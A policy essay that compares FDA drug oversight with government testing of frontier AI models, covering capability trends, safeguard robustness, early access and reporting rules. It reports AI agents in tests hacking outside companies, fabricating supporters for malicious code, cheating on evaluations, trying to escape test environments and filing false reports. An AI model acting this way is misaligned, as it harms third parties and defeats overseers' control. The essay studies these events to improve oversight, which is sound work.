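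A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of release, with their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses still has to obey the Act, but it can describe its compliance in its own way.

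California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed and the role of outside testers. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The internal-use summaries are unusual and valuable because outside testers rarely learn how a company uses a model it hasn't released.

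New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

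These laws will give officials more documents from more companies, but none sets a common test. Two developers may each report that their model gives no serious help with biological weapons, even though they asked different questions, used different amounts of computing, and defined "serious" differently. The FDA had the same problem with the companies' first searches for suicidal events in 2003. The AI Office could avoid it by asking each developer to run a shared set of tests in addition to the developer's own, using a stated model version and amount of computing.

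### The two regimes side by side

The table compares American drug applications with the voluntary testing of AI models in Britain and the United States.

| | Drug applications to the FDA | Models at AI testing institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every sponsor that wants to sell a new drug | Developers that agree to, plus any open-weight model |
| What arrives | Data on each patient, case report forms for deaths and some dropouts, a safety summary | A model, often with reduced safeguards |
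| Who runs the tests | Mostly the sponsor | Mostly the institute |
| Unfavourable internal results | The sponsor must submit them | The institute seldom gets them |
| Common format | eCTD for documents, CDISC for trial data | No shared standard across developers and institutes |
| Time available | Usually six or ten months | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners under the American order |
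| Changes during review | The sponsor must show that its evidence still applies | Developers may update the model several times |
| Main obstacle to comparison | Different patients, doses and lengths of trial | Different versions, safeguards, elicitation and computing budgets |
| If the firm refuses | It can't sell the drug | It can usually release the model anyway |

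## What have AI testing institutes learned by testing several developers' models?

The institutes' tests suggest that leading developers' models gain similar dangerous abilities, but that the safeguards on those abilities vary widely. Anyone with enough money to test released models could have learned much of what the institutes have published about abilities, while the findings about safeguards depend more on what developers show the institutes in private.

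### Two years of British tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is based on two years of tests. The table shows how the best results changed over that time.

| Task | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
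| Simplified steps towards self-replication, such as buying computing power | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts' score (2022) | 60% above it |

On the biology questions, the best model scored about 61%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete a cyber task normally requiring ten years' experience. Models still did badly on jobs with many stages. For example, they could find DNA sequences in databases but had trouble combining them into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering.

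In mid-2024 one model beat human experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so. We would expect this pattern if developers share a risk. An official who knew of this pattern could predict, before testing the next frontier model, that it would probably have the same ability.

A single developer could have learned much of this by buying access to its rivals' released models and writing its own questions. It would have had more trouble testing them on dangerous subjects, because it lacked the versions with different safeguards that AISI sometimes had.

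### Similar abilities, unequal protection

AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but some safeguards took far more work to defeat than others. In two tests of protection against biological misuse, its experts needed ten minutes to defeat one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another system, released six months later. Some recent systems had hardly any effective protection. Even a well-defended model's safeguards might be much easier to defeat on other subjects than on biology.

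AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which products it chooses to protect best. AISI also tested whether more capable models are harder to fool, by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with their resistance to attack in a public competition. Exam scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

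Some of the other 90% may reflect chance, or which attacks people happened to try, rather than effort. The R² of 0.097 is also uncertain if the comparison covered few models. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If that correlation is positive and comes from 20 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.66, so the link between ability and resistance could be fairly strong.

AISI has better evidence of how much effort companies put into their safeguards because it works with them directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both let it examine unreleased safeguards and internal documents. A competitor could time how long it takes to defeat the safeguards on a rival's public product, but it would not know how much work went into them or which designs had failed. I think this is the clearest example so far of cross-firm pooling in AI testing. Unfortunately, the public has to trust AISI's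 account of that effort, because the report gives no figures for what each company spent or how many people it assigned.

The finding also shows a limit of pooling. An institute may be able to estimate a new model's knowledge of biology from tests of other developers' models, but it has to attack the new model's safeguards to find out how good they are.

### What readers lose when nobody is named

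The *Frontier AI Trends Report* names no models or companies, so a bank that wants to buy an AI model can't tell whether it is getting the ten-minute safeguards or the seven-hour ones. Readers also can't tell whether those two systems came from the same company, which may have learned from its mistakes, or from different companies. In the second case, one company may simply have cared more about safeguards, and the other may not have improved at all.

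Officials lose less than customers do when developers' test results are kept private. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's findings feed into its regular work with AI companies, national security bodies and foreign partners. But a developer with weak safeguards is under less pressure to improve them if its customers don't know they are weak. American carmakers don't have this privacy, because the road safety agency publishes its crash test results.

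Leaving models unnamed probably helps AISI keep developers' cooperation, since a company might hesitate to volunteer its next model if AISI had publicly embarrassed it over the last one. But AISI has become more open, and many of its 2026 publications name the models it tested.

### Faster progress in 2026

AISI soon revised its estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. Its May 2026 paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the old rate.

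To calculate the doubling time, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then gives every model the same token budget, finds the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, and fits a curve to the best models of each period. Leaving out any one model changes the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

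The estimate of 4.7 months dates from February. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly, partly because it had only six tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Both jumps came in April. An official who saw only Anthropic's result might have taken it for one company's breakthrough. Similar progress at two companies in the same month suggested that others could soon follow. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its deployment, when a competitor would have known only its own unreleased models. Once both models were in use, more people could compare them, so AISI's advantage was mostly earlier access.

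AISI also tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The results show that both developers had reached a new level, but they don't establish which was ahead. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time.

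In the tests for cheating that AISI reported in July 2026, five models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were run 475 times each and broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between cheating and how capable the models were.

Researchers outside government have also measured the acceleration. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research, a private firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found that these capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The most capable models the article mentions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had both come out by February 2026. AISI calculates a doubling time of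 about 4.2 months from the nonprofit METR's results on software tasks, which test a related but broader skill.

These studies used different tasks and, in Lyptus's case, a 50% success rate instead of 80%, so the exact figures aren't comparable. But they strongly suggest that organizations other than a government institute could have noticed the trend. AISI contributed by confirming it with separate tests and seeing the April models early.

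### What the American centre has published

NIST counted more than 40 completed CAISI evaluations by May 2026, but CAISI appears to have published only a few. Most of its public assessments since 2025 concern Chinese models, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, after reports that officials had told it to stop (Budd, 2026).

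NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security gap was much larger. When testers used a common method of getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

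The result of comparing American models with DeepSeek's fits AISI's view that protection depends on effort. But the American models were also more capable, so the comparison can't show whether effort or capability explains the difference. The comparison didn't depend on secret information. DeepSeek's models were available to download, and a university with enough computing power could have run a similar comparison.

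A university might also have persuaded people more easily that it was neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". His comment gives readers a reason to look closely at how CAISI chose its tests, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

CAISI handled this problem better in its next major study of DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results. On the tests DeepSeek had selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about eight months behind.

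The table shows some of CAISI's results. The semi-private test is one that only a limited number of outsiders may have seen.

| Test | Access to questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
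| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests but 16 or 17 points lower on the non-public ones. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material similar to the public questions, deliberately or not. But the tests also measure different skills, and models that all score above 90% on a test have little room to differ.

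### How one model's results help to measure another

CAISI combined its results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model completes the task is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

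This is pooling in a statistical sense, because every model's results help CAISI estimate how hard the tasks are. Once it knows that, it can estimate a new model's ability from fewer tasks. A developer that tested only its own models would know less about the tasks' difficulty, especially for tasks that all of its models passed or all of them failed. But it could get much of the missing information by testing its competitors' released models.

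The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. The table raises some doubt about this, since V4 Pro does better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics but much worse at rewriting software. A regulator relying on an average across subjects could miss the one ability it is worried about.

### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a shorter gap than CAISI had. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks. V4 Pro performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

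V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier of cyber ability. Open models seem to keep up better on short tasks than on long ones, so AISI's estimate of a five-month lag and CAISI's estimate of eight months may both be right. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, though, because it has only a few such simulations.

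A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts won't help if V4 Pro always gets stuck at the same step, but if it sometimes gets past that step by luck, comparing the models on equal numbers of attempts understates how dangerous V4 Pro is.

AISI did not need early access to a frontier model for any of this, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched were already on the market. It mainly contributed its private tasks and its records from 2025, which let it show that the gap had narrowed.

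### A joint test of Kimi K3

Later in July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their findings a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model for download. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

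Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No closed model had completed it before that spring. One success in ten is much less dangerous than six in ten, but it suggests that defenders shouldn't rely on average scores to judge how much time they have.

For this comparison, the institutes had versions of the closed American models without the usual outer safeguards, so refusals were less likely to make the gap between those models and Kimi K3 look smaller than it was. An outsider could have tested Kimi K3 but would have found it harder to measure the American models.

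The institutes named both Chinese models but reported the leading American models' results as a group, without naming the models. American readers therefore learn more about the abilities of a Chinese model than about those of the American models, which may pose a greater danger.

### What early access added

The best evidence that early access is useful comes from changes developers made after the tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the two institutes.

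AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI had access to prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the internal models used to detect misuse. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, rule enforcement and filter training.

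Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes several versions of the filters it was developing for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually, but one led it to redesign its safeguards to address a whole class of similar problems. Such a redesign is easier before millions of people depend on the product.

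Early access contributed less to CAISI's best-known discovery at OpenAI, two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have exploited the flaws to take control of the systems the agent was using. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Early access helped CAISI understand the product's design, but CAISI found the flaws in the released version, where an independent expert might also have found them.

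OpenAI also says that some of the weaknesses AISI found would have been much harder to discover without AISI's special access. Fixing them may therefore have prevented fewer attacks than one would expect from the number of reports. But attackers can keep trying for months after a release, so they may eventually discover weaknesses that are hard to find in a week.

These are the companies' own accounts, and neither measures how much safer the company's products became. AISI believed that OpenAI's safeguards were substantially stronger by the end, but it was judging work it had taken part in. The accounts are still fairly convincing because they describe specific faults and repairs, including some that don't flatter the companies.

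Early access also gives governments more time to prepare. If an institute sees a frontier model one month before release, and open models match it four to seven months after release, officials have five to eight months to strengthen their networks before anyone can download a similar model. That is one month more than if they had waited for the release. AISI warns that open models may not catch up with the April 2026 jumps at the same pace, so the actual time could be longer or shorter.

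Private groups can also get this kind of access. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI (2026) describes another private tester, Irregular, whose work also covers other developers' models. In 2024 AISI argued that state testers have a special ability to use national security information. This matters most for weapons and cyberattacks, where a private tester may not know which details are dangerous.

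The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic describe are stronger evidence for early access than for cross-firm pooling. Each company fixed faults in its own products, and a tester with access to only that company's products might have found them. AISI and CAISI were testing both companies' products during 2025, so their staff could have used what they learned from one when testing the other, but neither company's account gives an example of this.

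## What can an institute do when several developers' models fail in the same way?

In July and August 2026, reports emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into outside companies' computer systems during testing. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. As with the antidepressants, several companies' products seemed to cause the same kind of harm, but the institutes, unlike the FDA, had no power to order anyone to investigate it.

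### Who noticed the breaches

| Date | Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| By late July | An OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to one of its tests |
| 28 July | Agents in an AISI test had been targeting outsiders since 25 July | AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers, and AISI published an account later |
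| 30 July | Anthropic's models had entered three companies' systems | Anthropic disclosed it |
| 5 August | A Meta model had hacked another company | The news website The Information reported it |

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Jake Taylor points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Taylor helped set up the American government's AI testing in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI.

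In these accounts, no testing institute discovered the developers' breaches or was the first to connect them. The victim found the first breach, and the public learned of the rest from the companies or the press. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement followed OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to check its records, much as GSK's results led the FDA to reread its files in 2003.

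AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) links its own case to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. It concludes that harm may now come from capable agents exceeding their instructions inside a research setting, as well as from people misusing public models. But AISI made this link after both companies had publicly disclosed their cases.

On 21 July, AISI reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had cheated on tests. Four days later, agents in AISI's own test began acting against outsiders. The cheating was an earlier clue because, although it was much milder, it also involved models breaking rules to finish a task. AISI admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough whether giving agents open internet access was still an acceptable risk.

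### One test, seven models

AISI had been comparing two simulated computer networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access, which it describes as common practice in such tests. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to support its request, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

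Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These figures don't show that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort. Had the runs been independent, a difference this large would have arisen by chance only about 2% of the time.

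The other five models never did this, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. A model that attacks outsiders in 1% of runs would have a 91% chance of not doing so in any of nine runs. Even a model that did so in a quarter of runs would have about an 8% chance.

The test itself may have caused part of the problem. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, though other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. If models from several companies fail under similar test conditions, those conditions may be partly to blame, and a common rule for running tests could help as much as a change in training. An institute could separate the effects of test conditions from those of training by giving the same models correct and faulty instructions, with and without filters, in a closed simulation.

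AISI seems to have used a failure in one developer's model to decide what to look for in another's, as the FDA did when it asked the makers of eight other drugs to repeat GSK's search. In July, Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI didn't need legal powers to do this because it already had access to both models.

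### From voluntary tests to a demand

On 3 August, days after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House said it had finalised its voluntary cyber tests for advanced American models. President Trump had ordered the tests in June, so they were not originally a response to the breaches. Officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to big companies.

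The government's tests measure how well a model can hack. The summer's breaches also raised the question of whether a model will attack someone without being told to. A hacking score may be a poor guide to this, since a model with a modest score could still attack strangers fairly often and a highly skilled one might never leave its assigned target. Unless the unpublished criteria also cover attacks made without instruction, a developer could complete the tests without learning much about the fault its model may share with others.

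By late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, from attempts to evade monitors to hijacked websites, according to Mills. That total is hard to interpret because it mixes successful attempts with failed ones, and real-world events with tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one kind, but the task in those runs was impossible without escaping. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents. Comparing two developers' counts will reveal little until someone classifies their incidents by one definition, as Columbia's experts did for the antidepressant trials.

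On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the president (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The commitment also covers protections against models entering systems unintentionally (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump said he would name about ten people to oversee the commitment. In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported.

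Ten days after the signing, the government took a firmer position. Anthropic had told officials that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Another of its models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The White House's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, then told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Its statement, quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), said that this was "not optional". This industry-wide demand, prompted by one company's failures, is the closest the American government has come to a class-wide order for AI. But the statement does not cite a law, define a threshold for reporting or mention a penalty.

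Three days later AISI published its views on technical best practice for companies developing frontier models. It identified the practices it considered most urgent and described how it would work with industry to develop them, so the publication was partly a plan for future standards.

| Response | Firms covered | What it asks for | If a firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA study order | Each company that receives one | A particular study by a deadline | Possible fines and a ban on shipping the drug between states |
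| American cyber tests, August | Developers that volunteer | Tests of hacking ability | Unpublished |
| Joint Commitment, September | Six signatories | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | No stated penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force statement, October | All AI companies | Immediate disclosure and repair | No stated penalty |
| AISI's best practice, October | Developers that choose to follow it | Practices AISI considers urgent | Nothing |

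None of the AI responses makes every developer investigate the same question in the same way, as the FDA can when it orders studies of related drugs. An equivalent order might require each developer to run its model 300 times on the same tasks in a simulated internet, with each run isolated from the others, and have independent experts classify every action against an outsider. If a model took no such action in 300 runs, its true rate on those tasks would probably be below 1%. AISI paid about $85 for one attempt at its simulated company network with Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $25,000 per model. Newer models may cost several times more, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of a heart trial with 16,000 patients.

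An institute would need no new powers to publish such a test and invite every developer to take it. It could also name those that declined, though they might then stop cooperating.

### How a veto produces evidence

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that the testing requirement and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator generally wants more certainty before a launch than the firm does, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would. The firm also follows the regulator's methods closely so that the regulator will accept its results.

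Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is safe, in the sense that it never attacks outsiders. An unsafe model would attack them in 10% of test runs. After n runs without an attack, the probability that the model is safe is:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

A developer that accepts 70% certainty can stop after nine clean runs, while a regulator that requires 99% makes it complete 44. The regulator may never have to use its veto, because the prospect of a refusal is enough to make the developer do the other 35 runs.

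Companies also care about their next product. Drug companies earn more from new drugs than old ones, so even a profitable company wants the FDA to think well of it. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, which release new models every few months.

The system works for drugs because the FDA can identify the product and the company, measure the main risks, and observe that tests are taking place. A new medicine would also be difficult to develop and sell in secret. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that having fairly few firms may help, which is true of frontier AI. But they argue that AI fits this system badly in other ways: the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, its risks may spread, and many different parties take part in building and using it.

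The 2026 incidents illustrate several of these difficulties. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber filters, a combination that customers can't buy. A regulator that had approved the commercial version would have learned little about this one. Responsibility was also divided, since Anthropic trained the model but AISI chose the settings. Some agents reused another agent's accounts, which is a small example of a risk that spreads. Outsiders can't easily observe tests inside an AI company, whereas American drug trials are registered with the FDA. Even OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own test.

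A veto over release would also have come too late, because the models did the damage during testing. The FDA avoids this problem because it can block or halt a drug trial. The equivalent for AI would be a review of any test that gives a dangerous model access to the open internet. The institutes' own tests would need the same review, preferably by someone else. AISI is tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring, and it plans to have the nonprofit METR independently review the incident.

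Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI, but they expect governments to learn first from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. The October reporting demand could help governments learn if officials define what companies have to report and keep the answers in comparable form.

### The case for secrecy

CAISI could have helped the public understand the summer's breaches, since it had agreements with five American developers. But on 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting it. Senator Budd's letter of 26 June responded to reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. If they had, the halt was incomplete, because CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but it still made the public less likely to learn whether CAISI's testers had seen the same behaviour in several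 developers' models.

Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also accepted much of the government's security case, calling the National Security Agency's expertise critical and warning that foreign governments might steal American technology or disrupt it with poisoned data. He wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of a weakness can show attackers how to exploit it until the developer fixes it. Results of classified tests may also reveal which attacks the government knows how to recognise.

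Taylor replies that the argument was settled long ago in cryptography. The algorithms that protect federal computers are public, and people trust them partly because NIST chose its newer standards through an open process. But a test of AI models becomes much less useful once the models have been exposed to its questions, while a well-designed cipher remains secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to stay secret.

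A government can still keep its test questions private while publishing which behaviour it measures, how many times it runs each model and what result counts as a failure. The FDA did this in 2008, when it published heart-risk limits for new diabetes drugs but kept patients' records confidential. Publishing a rule that agents under test must not attack outsiders would not help an enemy, although publishing an exact threshold for hacking ability might.

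Taylor proposes that CAISI publish one set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing synthetic material. Federal agencies could then require results from the public tests before buying a model. This would give developers a commercial reason to produce comparable evidence, even though nobody could block a release. The incentive would be weaker for a developer that sells little to the government.

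### Testers close to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November the Associated Press described the centre as reporting informally to a White House office. By then CAISSI had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

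The change could make the centre more effective, because the White House can put pressure on developers, as it did on OpenAI in June. If testers found the same fault in five companies' models, they could report it directly to officials whom those companies are afraid to ignore. But those officials also negotiate with the companies and want American AI to lead the world, so they may prefer not to hear, or let others hear, that a favoured company's model is dangerous. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't compare the testers' findings with the officials' response.

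Moving the testers back to NIST would not remove all political pressure. The FDA also answers to politicians, as the dispute over emergency contraception showed. But a company whose drug the FDA refuses to approve can demand a hearing and go to court.

AI developers have no comparable protection, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that calls the American arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". Cato's main example is June's export control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have the order lifted. Cato complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough. It also dislikes the FDA's approach, but considers it more predictable because the agency must decide on technical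 grounds tied to specific risks.

Carpenter and Ezell's argument suggests a further objection. A veto produces useful evidence because firms know which tests the regulator will rely on. A developer that fears an export order but doesn't know the criteria may put more effort into pleasing officials than into testing its model. An open-source developer that has never seen the framework can't prepare for it.

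Publishing the criteria would address much of Cato's criticism, because developers could run the tests before submitting a model and outsiders could check whether officials had treated two companies alike. Publication would not settle who may forbid a release or where a developer could appeal. Cato wants Congress to settle both by statute, though the same statute could create the formal veto that Cato opposes.

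## Could a network like the FDA's Sentinel monitor AI models after release?

A tester who runs a model a few thousand times before release will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations. Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason, so the FDA also monitors patients after a drug is approved. It does this partly through Sentinel, a network that lets it analyse the records of insurers and health systems without collecting them. A similar network could monitor some kinds of AI misuse, but only if someone other than the developers checks the counts of misuse.

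Congress called for such a system, covering 100 million people, in the same 2007 law that let the FDA order safety studies. After a pilot, the full version opened in February 2016, according to the FDA. By April 2024 it covered more than 371 million patient identifiers, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). That is more than the population of the United States, presumably because people who change insurers get a new identifier. About 128.7 million people were still gaining new records at that time, and the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* puts the current number at 138.7 million.

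### One question, from start to finish

In 2000 the FDA approved alosetron for women with a severe form of irritable bowel syndrome. The manufacturer soon withdrew it after reports of ischemic colitis, in which poor blood flow damages the bowel. Alosetron returned in 2002 with a boxed warning and a program to manage its risks. The FDA loosened the restrictions on prescribing it in 2016 and later considered dropping them. To decide, it needed to know how often women taking the drug developed ischemic colitis.

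1. The FDA chose women who had started alosetron between 2016 and 2020. For comparison, it chose women who had started eluxadoline, a drug with no known link to ischemic colitis.
2. The operations center, which works for the FDA under contract, sent a program to the organisations that hold the records. They had already converted their data to Sentinel's common data model, an agreed format in which prescriptions and diagnoses look the same everywhere.
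3. Each organisation ran the program on its own computers and returned summary results.
4. The center combined the results and reported to the FDA.

Suppose one insurer found three cases in its patients' combined 2,000 years of treatment, and another found two in 3,000. The center would calculate five cases in 5,000 years, or one per 1,000, without seeing anyone's medical record.

The real rates were consistent with those on alosetron's label. Based on these rates and other evidence, the FDA ended the restrictions on the original drug and its generic copies.

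Insurers pay for every company's drugs, so Sentinel can also study a whole class of drugs. After a published report described dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to find out how doctors prescribed beta-blockers to children and how often low blood sugar followed. It then approved a warning for all beta-blockers, based on data from Sentinel and several other sources.

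From 2016 to 2023, the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 170 safety concerns, according to a poster from the Sentinel Initiative (2024). Seventy-five of these assessments contributed to regulatory outcomes, including label changes for 12 concerns. Between 2022 and 2024, the agency decided after 17 Sentinel studies that it didn't need to act, and changed labels after only four.

It is harder to show that Sentinel has made patients safer. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After* (2026) found no overall association between the FDA's new powers under the 2007 law and how soon it first took safety action on a drug. Among drugs that faced action within five years of approval, the first action did come sooner. Sentinel is only one of those powers, so the study can't isolate its effect.

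### What side-effect reports leave out

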